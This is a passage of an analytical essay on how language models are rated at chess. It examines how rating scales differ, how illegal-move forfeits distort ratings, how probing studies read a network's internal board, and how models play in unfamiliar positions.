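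Kolasani and colleagues then tested the more promising models against Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. They assigned its weakest level a Chess.com rating of 250 and added 125 points for each level above that. The highest rating was 758, for o3 at low effort, compared with 611 for the average Chess.com player.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models play more than 800 games, mostly against each other, in four modes. In "bullet" the model had to answer without written reasoning, in "blitz" it could reason briefly, and "standard" was for reasoning models. In these three modes the model saw the position code and the last ten moves. In "blindfold" it saw only the moves and had to work out the position from them.

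No model beat Maia-1100, and a few ranked below a player that moves at random. Liu and colleagues also gave the models about a thousand Lichess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. Maia-1100 solved 74.6%, o3 solved 55.6%, and no other model reached 15%.

Later models have surpassed these results. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, twenty language model entries now rank above Maia-1100, although several are the same model at different effort settings. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort checkmated Maia-1900 in 30 moves.

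### Where each scale starts

Both studies and the Lichess-based leaderboard rated o3 and a random mover, so we can compare the scales directly.

| Player | LLM CHESS | ChessArena | Lichess-based leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | −122 | 1524 | 400 (fixed) |
| o3 | 758 (low effort) | 1948 | 1334 |
| Maia-1100 | not tested | 2220 | 1628 (fixed) |

A player that picks moves at random is rated −122 on one scale and 1524 on another. Kolasani and colleagues tested this random player against Dragon's weakest levels, and it lost so often that its rating came out negative. In ChessArena, every player started at 1500, and the random player stayed close to that because it played many models that were no better. The maintainer of the Lichess-based leaderboard assigned it 400, the lowest rating Lichess allows. The ratings of weak models on that leaderboard therefore depend partly on this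 choice and are not equivalent to Lichess ratings.

The scales agree better on the differences between players' ratings than on the ratings themselves. In ChessArena, o3 is 272 points behind Maia-1100, and on the Lichess-based leaderboard it is 294 points behind. This agreement is partly luck, since o3's leaderboard rating has a margin of error of more than 250 points. But o3's ratings of 1948 in ChessArena and 1334 on the leaderboard are at least compatible with the same playing strength.

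Different starting points can't fully explain the disagreement, because they wouldn't change the order of the models. GPT-5.5 came second on ChessBench with a rating of 1119, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 1029. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, GPT-5.4 at high effort is rated 1148, while GPT-5.5 is rated between 378 and 523 depending on its reasoning setting, and at one setting it ranks below the random mover.

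Unreported differences in reasoning effort might explain some of these reversals, since the leaderboard rates Gemini 3 Pro at 1963 with high effort and 623 with medium. The way a test handles the position and the rules can also lower a model's rating by many points.

### How much help the model gets

The table compares the designs of four tests. Kaggle Game Arena is a platform where Google DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle have leading models play each other.

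| Test | Opponents | What the model sees | List of legal moves | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM CHESS | Random mover, then Dragon | A picture of the board, on request | On request | Three failed attempts in a row lose the game |
| ChessArena | Other models, a random mover and Maia-1100 | Position code and last ten moves, or only the moves | Usually supplied | Failure to produce a legal move loses the game |
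| Kaggle Game Arena | Other models | Text only | No | Four attempts per move in the 2025 exhibition |
| Lichess-based leaderboard | Bots with fixed ratings and other models | Position code, text diagram and move record | No | The second illegal move loses the game |

Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, published at the launch of Game Arena in August 2025, said that every pair of models would play more than a hundred matches. Chessdom later quoted the organisers as saying 40 or more. Either number is enough to rank those models against each other fairly reliably, but not to show how their ratings compare with those of human players.

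Liu and colleagues tested some models with and without a list of legal moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rating of 1819 with the list and 1616 without it. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, rated 87 points higher with the list, and GPT-4.1 rated 63 points higher. The last two differences are within the ratings' margins of error, but all three models rated higher with the list.

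The format can matter even more. When o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, played the random mover at low effort, it scored 73% if it had to request the board and the legal moves. It scored 97% if Kolasani and colleagues put both in the prompt, so it only had to choose a move. By the rating formula, that is a gain of about 400 points. Thirty games are too few for a precise figure, and a second model, Grok 3 Mini, gained much less. Still, LLM CHESS evidently measured partly how well a model could follow a procedure for requesting information.

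Some public leaderboards give models the full position and the legal moves. Chess Arena, for example, an open server unrelated to the study by Liu and colleagues, shows the position as both a diagram and a list of pieces. Its operator describes the rating scale as arbitrary. In September 2026 the top-rated model, Claude Opus 5, had a rating of 1779 after two games.

### What forfeits do to a rating

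Suppose a model plays as well as a person rated 1800 but forfeits 20% of its games by making illegal moves. If it plays opponents rated 1500, the rating formula gives it an expected score of 0.849 in the games it completes. It completes only 80% of them, so its overall score is

0.8 × 0.849 = 0.679

To turn a score S against opponents rated Ro into a rating, we run the formula backwards:

R = Ro + 400 × log10(S/(1 − S))

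For a score of 0.679 against opponents rated 1500, this gives 1630. The forfeits have cost the model 170 points.

If the opponents are instead rated 1000, the model wins almost every game it completes, with an expected score of 0.990, but forfeits reduce its overall score to 0.792. The formula then gives a rating of only 1232. The model plays just as well and forfeits just as often, but its rating is another 400 points lower because its opponents are weaker.

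| Opponents' rating | Score without forfeits | Score with 20% forfeits | Measured rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.9997 | 0.800 | 641 |
| 1000 | 0.990 | 0.792 | 1232 |
| 1500 | 0.849 | 0.679 | 1630 |
| 1800 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 1730 |
| 2000 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 1751 |

A player who forfeits a fifth of the games can't score more than 80%, even against the weakest opponent, which limits the player's rating to 241 points above the opponent's. Against strong opponents, a forfeit often replaces a game the player would have lost anyway, so forfeits lower the rating by less, approaching 39 points as the opponents get stronger.

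A good player can forfeit 20% of its games while making very few illegal moves. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, 99.5% of GPT-6 Astra's moves were legal at the first attempt. If it makes 40 moves per game and its illegal moves occur independently, it would forfeit about 18% of its games in a test that ended the game at the first illegal move. If only the second illegal move ended the game, it would forfeit less than 2%.

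Forfeits may explain GPT-5.5's puzzling results. At high effort, 97.2% of its first attempts were legal, so by the same calculation it would forfeit about 31% of its games even with one illegal move forgiven. A player who forfeits that often can't get a rating much above 540 by playing the random mover, however good its other moves are. But judging by the legality score in the essay, no more than 11% of the model's games on ChessBench contained an illegal move. The two tests may have presented the position differently.

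Forfeits could also explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro received such different ratings. Its legality score on ChessBench implies that it made illegal moves in at most 19% of its games, and according to the essay, an illegal move loses the game. By the same calculation, a player of 2037 strength who forfeited 19% of its games would be rated 1149 against opponents rated about 900. The essay doesn't give the opponents' ratings, so this is only a possible explanation.

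Kolasani and colleagues published the scores against each level of Dragon, so we can check the measured ratings in LLM CHESS. If Dragon's labels were accurate and only chess skill decided the games, a model's scores against all the levels would give roughly the same rating. The table applies the formula to each score, without the 35 points that Kolasani and colleagues added because the models always played Black.

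| Dragon's rating | Score of o3 (low effort) | Implied rating of o3 | Score of Grok 3 Mini (high effort) | Implied rating of Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 81.8% | 511 | 51.5% | 260 |
| 375 | 72.7% | 545 | 48.5% | 365 |
| 500 | 75.8% | 698 | 41.2% | 438 |
| 625 | 68.2% | 757 | 38.2% | 541 |
| 750 | 71.9% | 913 | 25.0% | 559 |
| 1375 | 3.0% | 772 | not tested | not tested |

The implied ratings rise steadily over the first five levels. A player rated 913 should score about 98% against Dragon's weakest level, but o3 scored 82%. Forfeits would produce this pattern. OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes took longer than ten minutes to answer, which counted as a loss in the games against Dragon.

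But Grok 3 Mini, which is not an OpenAI model, shows the same climb. In its case, a more likely cause is that Dragon's lower levels are closer in strength than their labels suggest. If so, o3's published rating of 758 depends on which levels it played, and the stated margin of error is too small because it covers only chance variation in the game results.

Whether forfeits should count depends on what the rating is meant to measure. A player who can't reliably make legal moves is a worse player, and would be treated as one in a tournament. But someone who wants to know how well a model judges positions needs a rating that excludes forfeits. LLM CHESS now reports results both ways. According to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, one of the benchmark's charts shows a win rate that ignores games lost by failing to follow instructions.

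### What a rating shows about how a model chooses moves

A high rating over dozens of complete games shows that the model finds sound moves in most of the positions it reaches, which rules out guessing. Because a rating measures only results, it doesn't show whether the model recognized those moves or found them by looking ahead, or how accurately it tracked the board.

Three players on the Lichess-based leaderboard have nearly the same rating, so a match between any two of them should be close, but they choose their moves in different ways. Maia-1100, rated 1628, predicts what a person would play. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated 1587 with high effort, writes out its reasoning before it moves. The completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, rated 1643, gives its move without writing out any reasoning.

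In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratings in Game Arena. Google wrote in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that language models use pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow their search, much as people do. The ratings don't support this, because a brute-force engine could have earned the same ones. Google also cited the models' written thoughts, which mention familiar ideas such as pawn structure. These are better evidence, but a model could write about pawn structure and still pick its move for another reason.

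Improvements in a rating are just as hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on conversations about chess and games from ChessArena, then rewarded it for moves that Stockfish rated highly. Its rating with a list of legal moves rose from 1335 to 1776. In a separate test, it chose one of Stockfish's top three moves 40% of the time with the list, up from 13%, but only 20% of the time without it. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model may still depend on memorisation. The higher rating alone can't show whether it does or whether it has learned to calculate.

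Strength can also vary with the task. OpenAI's model of 11 December 2025, evidently GPT-5.2, solved 60% of Epoch AI's puzzles, compared with 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In games on the Lichess-based leaderboard, GPT-5.2 at high effort is about a thousand points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Illegal moves explain little of that gap, since 99.7% of GPT-5.2's first attempts were legal. GPT-5.2 may have reasoned for longer on the puzzles. Occasional blunders also matter more in games. A model that plays one terrible move in every forty will lose to most competent opponents, but at the same failure rate it would miss only two or three puzzles in a hundred.

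Even on the same test, two very different players can get the same rating. Against opponents rated 1500, a player of 1800 strength that forfeits a fifth of its games through illegal moves has the same expected rating as a player of 1630 strength that never makes an illegal move. Researchers have to look at individual moves to tell such players apart, beginning with the illegal ones.

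## Do language models keep track of the board?

An illegal move doesn't always mean that a player has lost track of the pieces, so it helps to sort illegal moves by cause.

| Illegal move | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Moving a piece that is no longer there, or moving a bishop like a knight | A wrong record of what stands on one square |
| Moving through another piece, or onto a square that holds one's own piece | A wrong record of the piece in the way, or a failure to check the path |
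| Leaving the king in check, or moving it into check | A wrong record of an enemy piece, or a failure to notice what it attacks |
| Castling after losing the right to castle | A wrong record of earlier moves, or ignorance of the rule |

Castling is unusual because the arrangement of the pieces alone doesn't determine whether it is legal. A king that has moved and returned to its starting square may not castle. The position code includes the castling rights, but someone working from the move record has to check the whole game for moves by the king and the rook.

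Moving into check is closer to a failure to look ahead, because to avoid it a player has to consider whether the opponent could capture the king next.

### GPT-4's three illegal king moves

In March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, Rafael Harth played White against it in a chat window. Neither side wrote out the board. Harth (2023) reports in *A chess game against GPT-4* that the model played reasonably until near the end, apart from one early tactic.

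That tactic came at move 11. White's queen was attacking GPT-4's bishop on a6, and the bishop's only defender was a knight on c7. GPT-4 moved its queen and left the bishop where it was. Harth captured the knight and then the bishop, which left him a piece ahead. Three moves later GPT-4 wrote that White had a small advantage, while Stockfish put the advantage at more than five pawns.

GPT-4 commented on every move, and its comments went wrong before its moves became illegal. When the players traded queens on move 17, it wrote that it had kept the material balanced, although it was still a piece down. On move 20 it moved a bishop to b4 and wrote that this pinned White's knight to the rook on c1. It was right about where the rook was but wrong about the pin, because the bishop attacked the knight along a diagonal that doesn't lead to c1. The knight did shield the rook, but from Black's rook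 on c7. Harth objected that there was no rook on c1, but the published moves show that he put one there on move 9 and left it there until move 23.

On moves 29 and 30 GPT-4 gave away a pawn and a knight. Harth's capture of the knight put Black's king in check on c5, and the king's only legal move was to c6. GPT-4 proposed three others:

- It first proposed capturing the pawn on c4, which White's bishop on a6 protected.
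- Its next proposal was d5, a square that the same white pawn attacked.
- It also proposed b6, where Black's own pawn had stood since move 9.

All three squares are next to c5, so GPT-4 tracked the king's position correctly and moved it the way a king moves. Two of its answers put the king on a square attacked by a white piece. The move to b6 is the best evidence that GPT-4 had the position wrong, though it could also have tracked the pawn correctly and failed to check the square.

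### Getting to the end of a game

Hailey Collet, who commented on Harth's post, had run hundreds of games between an OpenAI model and Stockfish, mostly at Stockfish's lowest level. On every turn, Collet's program sent a new prompt with the model's colour and the move record. Adding a position code to the record, or replacing the record with one, worked less well. If the model answered with an illegal move, the next prompt listed the illegal moves it had tried, and after a few failures the model forfeited the game.

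The model completed about one game in 40. Collet then gave it a list of all legal moves on its second and third attempts, and it completed about one in 10. Losing track of the board can't fully explain the remaining forfeits, because the model could have copied a move from the list.

Collet estimated that the model played at a rating of 1300 to 1400 until late in the middlegame, well beyond any opening it could have memorised, and found that it played much worse after that. Another commenter, GoteNoSente, was surprised by the low completion rate and had never had to abandon a game. But GoteNoSente usually beat the model by about move 30, so most of those games ended before the stage where Collet's model played badly.

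GoteNoSente also checked on every turn that the model had correctly reproduced the game so far. Repeating the moves may have helped. In a comment on *Sydney can play chess and kind of keep track of the board*, a club player describes two games against ChatGPT. In the first, the model tried illegal moves from move 19 onwards. In the second, the player told it to repeat the whole move record on every turn, and it made no illegal moves before losing on move 28. The moves were already in the conversation, but repeating them puts a clean record directly before the answer, much as in the game records a model trains on. Two games are too few to show that the repetition made the difference.

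### Asking a model where the pieces are

Two of Harth's readers gave GPT-4 the first six moves of his game and asked it to list all the legal moves. It first drew the board, with only seven columns and with pawns on Black's back row. Harth pointed out that many of the pieces were correct if you counted from the left. When the readers asked again, GPT-4 skipped the drawing and listed some, but not all, of the legal moves. A bad drawing is therefore weak evidence about the board a model uses to choose its moves, because drawing is a separate task that the model can fail at.

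Benchmarks test board tracking with questions that a program can mark. In PGN2FEN, which Aidan Cooper published in 2025, a model reads a move record and must write the exact code for the resulting position. Wen and colleagues cite it as evidence that models fail to reconstruct positions after long sequences of moves.

The ChessQA benchmark has 1,100 questions about the board and the rules. In some, the model gets a position code and must list the pieces, the squares a piece controls or every legal move. In others, it gets a position and up to 15 further moves, and must give the code for the resulting position. An answer that leaves out one legal move scores nothing. GPT-5, reasoning at medium effort, got 97% of these questions right in 2025.

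This is a good result, but 15 moves, counting each side's separately, is less than eight full turns, a small part of most games. ChessQA also starts from a stated position, so a high score shows that a model can read a board and update it for a short time.

GPT-5 can make mistakes even in reading a position code. In some answers it put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece, then based an illegal move on the mistake. To test whether these misreadings were causing errors, Wen and colleagues added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to the prompts. The list added no new information, but the models' scores rose significantly.

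Another approach is to hide the position and see how much worse a model plays. Liu and colleagues rated four models both with the position code and without it, in blindfold mode.

| Model | Rating with the position code | Rating with only the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 1830 | 1687 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1686 | 1699 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1654 | 1625 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1553 | 1437 |

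Two models lost more than 100 points and two hardly changed. If these models could not work out the board from the moves, we would expect their performance to collapse. However, all the models also received a list of legal moves, which shows where the player's own movable pieces stand and which squares they can reach, so they did not have to work out the whole board from the earlier moves alone.

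### Networks that learn only from moves

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) tested board tracking without asking models to draw or explain the position. They trained transformers only on chess games, with each move written as its starting and ending squares. For example, "g1f3" means that the piece on g1 moves to f3. The notation doesn't name the piece, so the network has to infer which one is moving.

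Suppose a game begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. d4 h6, and the researchers give the network f1 as the starting square of the next move. The white bishop there can legally move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network predicts g1, it is probably treating the bishop as another piece, because bishops don't move sideways. If it predicts g2, the move is diagonal, as a bishop's should be, but the prediction fails to account for the white pawn on that square.

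Toshniwal and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 positions, each between 51 and 100 single moves into a game the networks had not trained on. A network trained on 15,000 games gave a legal destination 74.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for one trained on 50,000 games and 97.7% for one trained on 200,000. The table shows how the illegal answers changed.

| Training games | Impossible for the piece on that square | Path blocked | King left in check |
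|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

Mistakes about which piece was moving almost disappeared, while the other errors declined more slowly. The network needs the history of one square to identify a piece, but it has to combine information about several squares correctly to check a path or an attack on the king.

The network did worse when the researchers chose a different piece from the one the players had moved. It then gave a legal destination 91.9% of the time and left its king in check 49 times. None of the 49 errors came from the 619 positions where the king was not in check and another piece was moving. But when the king was already in check and the network had to move another piece, it failed in 16 of 33 positions. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the network may imitate how people usually respond to check without having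 learned a general method for detecting it.

When the network trained on 50,000 games could see only the last 50 squares in the record, or 25 single moves, instead of the whole game, its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. It needed the early moves to work out where the pieces were, whereas a person can look at the board and play without remembering how the position arose.

### Reading the board from inside a network

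Legal moves are indirect evidence that a model tracks the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for the board in the network's internal activity. He trained two chess-only transformers on 16 million Lichess games, one character at a time, without giving them the rules. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish, whose rating he estimated at about 1300. In a sample of 100 games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't reciting games it had seen.

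A transformer processes text in layers, and in Karvonen's networks each layer produces 512 numbers. He took these numbers as the network was about to predict a move and trained a probe to work out from them what stood on one square. There are 13 possibilities for a square, since it can be empty or hold one of six kinds of white piece or six kinds of black piece. The probe calculates

P = softmax(A · W)

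Here A is the list of 512 numbers and W is a table of 512 × 13 weights. Multiplying them gives 13 scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Karvonen trained a separate probe for every square and every layer on 10,000 games, then tested the probes on another 10,000.

The best set of probes identified 99.6% of squares correctly, or about one wrong square in every four positions. The same method applied to a network with random weights got 74.7% right, or about 16 wrong squares per position, presumably because many squares are empty or hold the same piece in most games. Only the gap between the two figures is evidence that the trained network learned to represent the board.

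Karvonen also trained a probe to tell whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe trained on the network with random weights. Estimating the player's skill helps a network predict moves, because weak and strong players choose different moves.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Karvonen edited the activity to see whether the moves changed:

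1. He found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2.
2. He took the probe's weights for "my pawn on c2" and subtracted them from the network's activity, leaving the game record unchanged.
3. He had the network produce five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without that pawn.

He repeated this in 5,000 positions. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the larger network's moves were legal on the altered board, because it often moved the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92.0%. So the network was using the information the probe had found, or something closely tied to it. But deleting the c2 pawn also made the network's representation of the other pawns less distinct.

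Editing the network's estimate of player skill changed how well it played. Karvonen averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference to push the network towards stronger or weaker play. In ordinary games against Stockfish's weakest level, the push towards strong play raised the network's score only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while the push towards weak play cut it to 11.9%. When the games began with 20 random moves, the network scored 16.7% without a push and 43.2% with the push towards strong play.

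Random opening moves resemble weak play, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of games that began with them as low-skill. The network apparently continued these games as a weak player would. A language model's bad move can therefore be an accurate prediction of bad play, even when the model represents the board correctly and could find a better move.

### What probes leave open

Karvonen's method comes from research on Othello, a board game with simpler rules. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that in the first experiments, nonlinear probes misread 26.2% of squares in an untrained network and 1.7% in a trained one. Nonlinear probes can do substantial calculations of their own, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a probe may have computed the board itself. In principle, a powerful enough probe could work out the position from a copy of the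 moves alone.

A linear probe like Karvonen's can only add up weighted numbers, so it can't follow a game by itself. Linear probes at first performed close to chance on Othello. They worked once researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, an approach Karvonen also adopted. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this success is significant because a network could have stored the board in a form too complex for a linear probe to read.

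Even a probe that is accurate on average over ordinary games can miss a network's weak spots. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess transformers and built opponents to induce illegal moves. On each turn, one opponent chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against a network trained on ten million games of random legal moves, it forced an illegal move in 97% of games. When the opponent instead played the move to which the network gave the highest probability, the same network made an illegal move in 17% of games.

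None of the 24 networks met the standard of never answering a legal sequence of moves with an illegal one. That standard is very strict, and the opponent could see the network's probabilities for every reply. A person might also make more mistakes against an opponent who could see which ones were tempting.

In another experiment, Balogh and Jelasity had the opponent choose moves that made the probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. If the network relied on the board that the probe read, this opponent should have forced illegal moves in more games than one that moved at random. It forced an illegal move in only 54% of games, compared with 67% for the random opponent. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that in most of their networks, the board read by the probe had no causal role in choosing the next move.

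This result appears to contradict Karvonen's, but it comes from reading the board at the network's last layer. His probes were most accurate earlier, at layer 6 of the smaller network's 8 layers and layer 12 of the larger one's 16. When he edited one layer at a time in the smaller network, an edit at layer 5 made 85.5% of the moves legal on the altered board, while an edit at the last layer made 42.5% legal, hardly better than no edit. Both results could be right, because the network may use the board in its middle layers to choose a move. The board would then still be readable at the last layer but no longer affect the choice.

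### Do illegal moves show that there is no adequate board?

The essay *ChessBench*, posted on a York University website in July 2026, argues that leading language models lack an adequate internal model of the board. According to jonathan (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, Claude wrote the essay after repeated pushback, having at first disputed that language models fall short of a competent human at chess. Claude's eventual agreement is therefore not independent support for the argument.

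The essay relies on a legality score that the benchmark calls coherence, which is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without any illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.915, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764. The essay contrasts these with a score of about 1 for any person who has learned the rules, but it cites no data for people, and little such data exists.

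These scores may reflect nearly the same behaviour as the figures of over 99% on the Lichess-based leaderboard, although they look much worse. Suppose a model makes 40 moves per game, each move is legal with probability m, and the game ends at the first illegal move. Then the share of games without an illegal move is m^40 and the coherence score is m^41. The table uses these formulas to convert the scores.

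| Model | Coherence score | Implied share of legal moves | Legal first attempts on the Lichess-based leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 99.8% | 99.7% (high effort) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 99.7% | 96.8% to 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 99.5% | 99.5% to 99.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | 99.3% | no entry |
| o3 | 0.716 | 99.2% | 99.2% |

The two sources give very similar figures for three of the four models they both cover. The figures are approximate because the conversion assumes that illegal moves are equally likely throughout a game, which Collet's experience contradicts.

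A model that makes legal moves 99% of the time must get a lot about the board right. There are 4,032 ways to name a starting square and a different destination, and in a typical middlegame only 30 or 40 of them are legal. A model with no information about the position would almost never pick a legal move. The models' board could still be inadequate, if "adequate" means good enough to play every game without an illegal move. By that standard Karvonen's network is also inadequate, even though its board is accurate enough for researchers to read and edit.

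The essay's main experimental evidence is that a list of legal moves raised Claude Opus's share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The essay calls this decisive, but the list removes the need to work out which moves are legal, and it doesn't show where all the pieces are. A model could track the board perfectly and still get the legal moves wrong. The essay includes this point in one passage but still concludes that the result confirms a failure to track the board. Such a failure also wouldn't explain the other 27% of moves, since a model can choose from a list without knowing the board. Some of those may be unreadable answers, which Pleiss and colleagues found to be common with Claude Opus 4.6.

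The essay doesn't say which version of Claude Opus produced the 8% figure or what input the model was given. The figure is puzzling because even Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, made 85.4% of its moves legally at the first attempt on the Lichess-based leaderboard. The 8% probably reflects an unusual prompt or answer format, and is weak evidence of how leading models usually play.

The essay also blames the models' design, arguing that they have had more than enough training data. Karvonen's results count against this, because his much smaller network has the same basic design and made legal moves 99.8% of the time from the move record alone. But his results don't show that general models track the board equally well.

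People often defend language models' bad chess by saying that the models have to play blindfold, without seeing the board. *A Harness for LLM Chess*, a post on Lichess, blames most of the bad chess on bad prompting, including the games in which ChatGPT produces a rook from nowhere or captures through another piece. This defence is reasonable for Harth's game, in which GPT-4 had only the moves, but less convincing for the Lichess-based leaderboard, which supplies the position on every turn. On that leaderboard, 8.8% of GPT-5's first attempts were still illegal when it played without written reasoning, so it was failing to read the position or to apply the rules to it. At medium reasoning effort, all of its first attempts were legal over 22 games.

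## Do language models play worse in unfamiliar positions?

A model could find a good move in at least three ways. It could recall the position and the usual reply from its training text, interpolate by adapting moves that worked in similar positions, or apply the rules to work out how each piece can move and what each move allows. All three work in a standard opening, so good play there doesn't show which one a model uses. In a position unlike any in the training text, recall fails and interpolation has few similar positions to draw on, but the rules still apply.

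Pleiss and colleagues built a test on this idea. They gave each model three sets of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. These are well-known openings.
- Random-move positions came from playing ten random legal moves for each side from the start of a game. None was in the database, but they still look roughly like early games.
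- Scattered positions had the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The models received a position code and had one chance to name the best move. Each ran at its lowest reasoning setting, if it had one. The table shows how often their answers were illegal and how many centipawns they lost on average, counting an illegal move as a loss of 1,000.

| Model | Illegal, familiar | Illegal, random-move | Illegal, scattered | Loss, familiar | Loss, random-move | Loss, scattered |
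|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5 | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 35 | 434 | 830 |

Every model did worse in the random-move positions than in the familiar ones, and worse again in the scattered ones. (The GPT rows use moves written as starting and ending squares, and the other two rows use standard notation. The GPT models showed the same pattern in both.)

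Pleiss and colleagues report illegal-move rates of 74.7% for GPT-3.5, 41.47% for GPT-4o and 33.8% for GPT-5. These rates pool all 1,500 positions, a third of which are standard openings, so they don't measure play in unfamiliar positions alone. The pooling can be checked from the 41.47% figure, which matches 622 illegal moves in 1,500 but is not a multiple of 0.2%, as a rate for one set of 500 would be. In the scattered positions alone, the rate in standard notation was at least 70% for all three models.

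They also report that the loss was 4.75 times as high in random-move positions as in familiar ones, and 7.79 times as high in scattered ones. Each figure is an average of the three GPT models' ratios, which differ widely. The paper's other percentages imply that the ratio for scattered positions was 1.7 for GPT-3.5, 5.2 for GPT-4o and 16 for GPT-5. GPT-3.5 has the smallest ratio because it already played very badly in familiar positions, and the loss can't go above 1,000. Even the engine Leela Chess Zero's average loss ranged from 3.9 in its best set to 53.7 in its worst, a ratio of 14. A high ratio may therefore mean only that a player is very good at openings.

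### How much of the loss comes from illegal moves

If a share i of a model's moves is illegal and its legal moves lose L centipawns on average, its average loss is

1000i + (1 − i)L

Each illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, so a model that makes illegal moves 30% of the time and loses 100 centipawns with its legal moves has an average loss of 370, of which 300 comes from illegal moves. In scattered positions, illegal moves account for 650 of the 838 centipawns GPT-5 loses on average, so most of the apparent collapse in its play comes from making more illegal moves.

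The next table shows the losses from legal moves alone. Pleiss and colleagues published these figures for the GPT models, and those for the other two models are calculated with the formula.

| Model | Familiar | Random-move | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54 | 394 | 749 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 325 | 535 |
| GPT-5 | 26 | 292 | 537 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 136 | 439 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 318 | 392 |

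The models' legal moves were also worse in scattered positions, but a careless move may lose more there because, for example, a queen can be under attack from the start. Pleiss and colleagues therefore compared the models with a player that picks legal moves at random. GPT-5's legal moves lost about a quarter as much as random ones in familiar positions, but none of the GPT models' legal moves were better than random in scattered positions.

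This comparison is flawed because GPT-5's average covers only the 175 scattered positions where it found a legal move, while the random player's average covers all 500. In more than half of the scattered positions, the player to move is in check and may have only one or two legal moves, so a random choice will often be the right one. The random player may therefore have had an easier set of positions. A fair comparison would score both players on those 175 positions.

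### Trouble with check

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence. They argue that the best move may be harder to judge in an unfamiliar position, but the rules for legal moves are the same in every position and can be checked with a fixed procedure. A player who knows the rules should therefore need more time in an unfamiliar position but should not break the rules more often.

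But that procedure is harder to carry out in the scattered positions. The player to move was in check in 270 of them, compared with 17 of the random-move positions and 2 of the familiar ones. A player in check must get out of it immediately, so most moves that would normally be legal are not. In one scattered position, White was in check and had a pawn one step from promotion. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn and GPT-5 captured with its knight, but both moves left the king in check.

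Between 57% and 97% of each model's illegal moves in the scattered set came in positions where the king was in check. The highest figure is for GPT-5 at moderate reasoning effort, which made only about 60 illegal moves in that set. Toshniwal and colleagues found the same weakness in a small network trained only on chess, so it isn't limited to scattered boards.

Checks don't explain the whole increase in illegal moves. In positions without a check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate still rose from 32.7% in the random-move set to 51.7% in the scattered set, and the other models' rates rose too. This smaller rise is better evidence that unfamiliarity itself causes illegal moves, although the scattered boards also differ in other ways, such as having fewer pieces and a much more variable number of legal moves.

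Claude's illegal-move rate in scattered positions is 72%, but it falls to 54% without the 200 of its 500 answers that reached the length limit. Those answers ran long because Claude began reasoning in plain text when the prompt asked for a bare answer in a fixed format. Claude may have needed the extra reasoning most in the hardest positions, so neither figure reliably measures how well it knows the rules.

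No people played these positions. Pleiss and colleagues think people would keep to the rules, and they cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which experts and novices had to detect checks. When letters replaced the usual symbols for the pieces, the players slowed down but still made errors less than 1% of the time. The models struggle most with check, so the experiment is relevant, but spotting a check on a simplified display is much easier than choosing a legal move from a position code. A person who had to read strings like "2p5" without drawing the board might make quite a few illegal moves.

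### Unfamiliar positions in ordinary games

Ordinary games also reach unfamiliar positions quickly. Pleiss and colleagues generated 50 games by repeatedly choosing one of an engine's three best moves, then looked up every position in a database of 2.7 million games. Most of the early positions were in the database, but by around move 30 almost none were.

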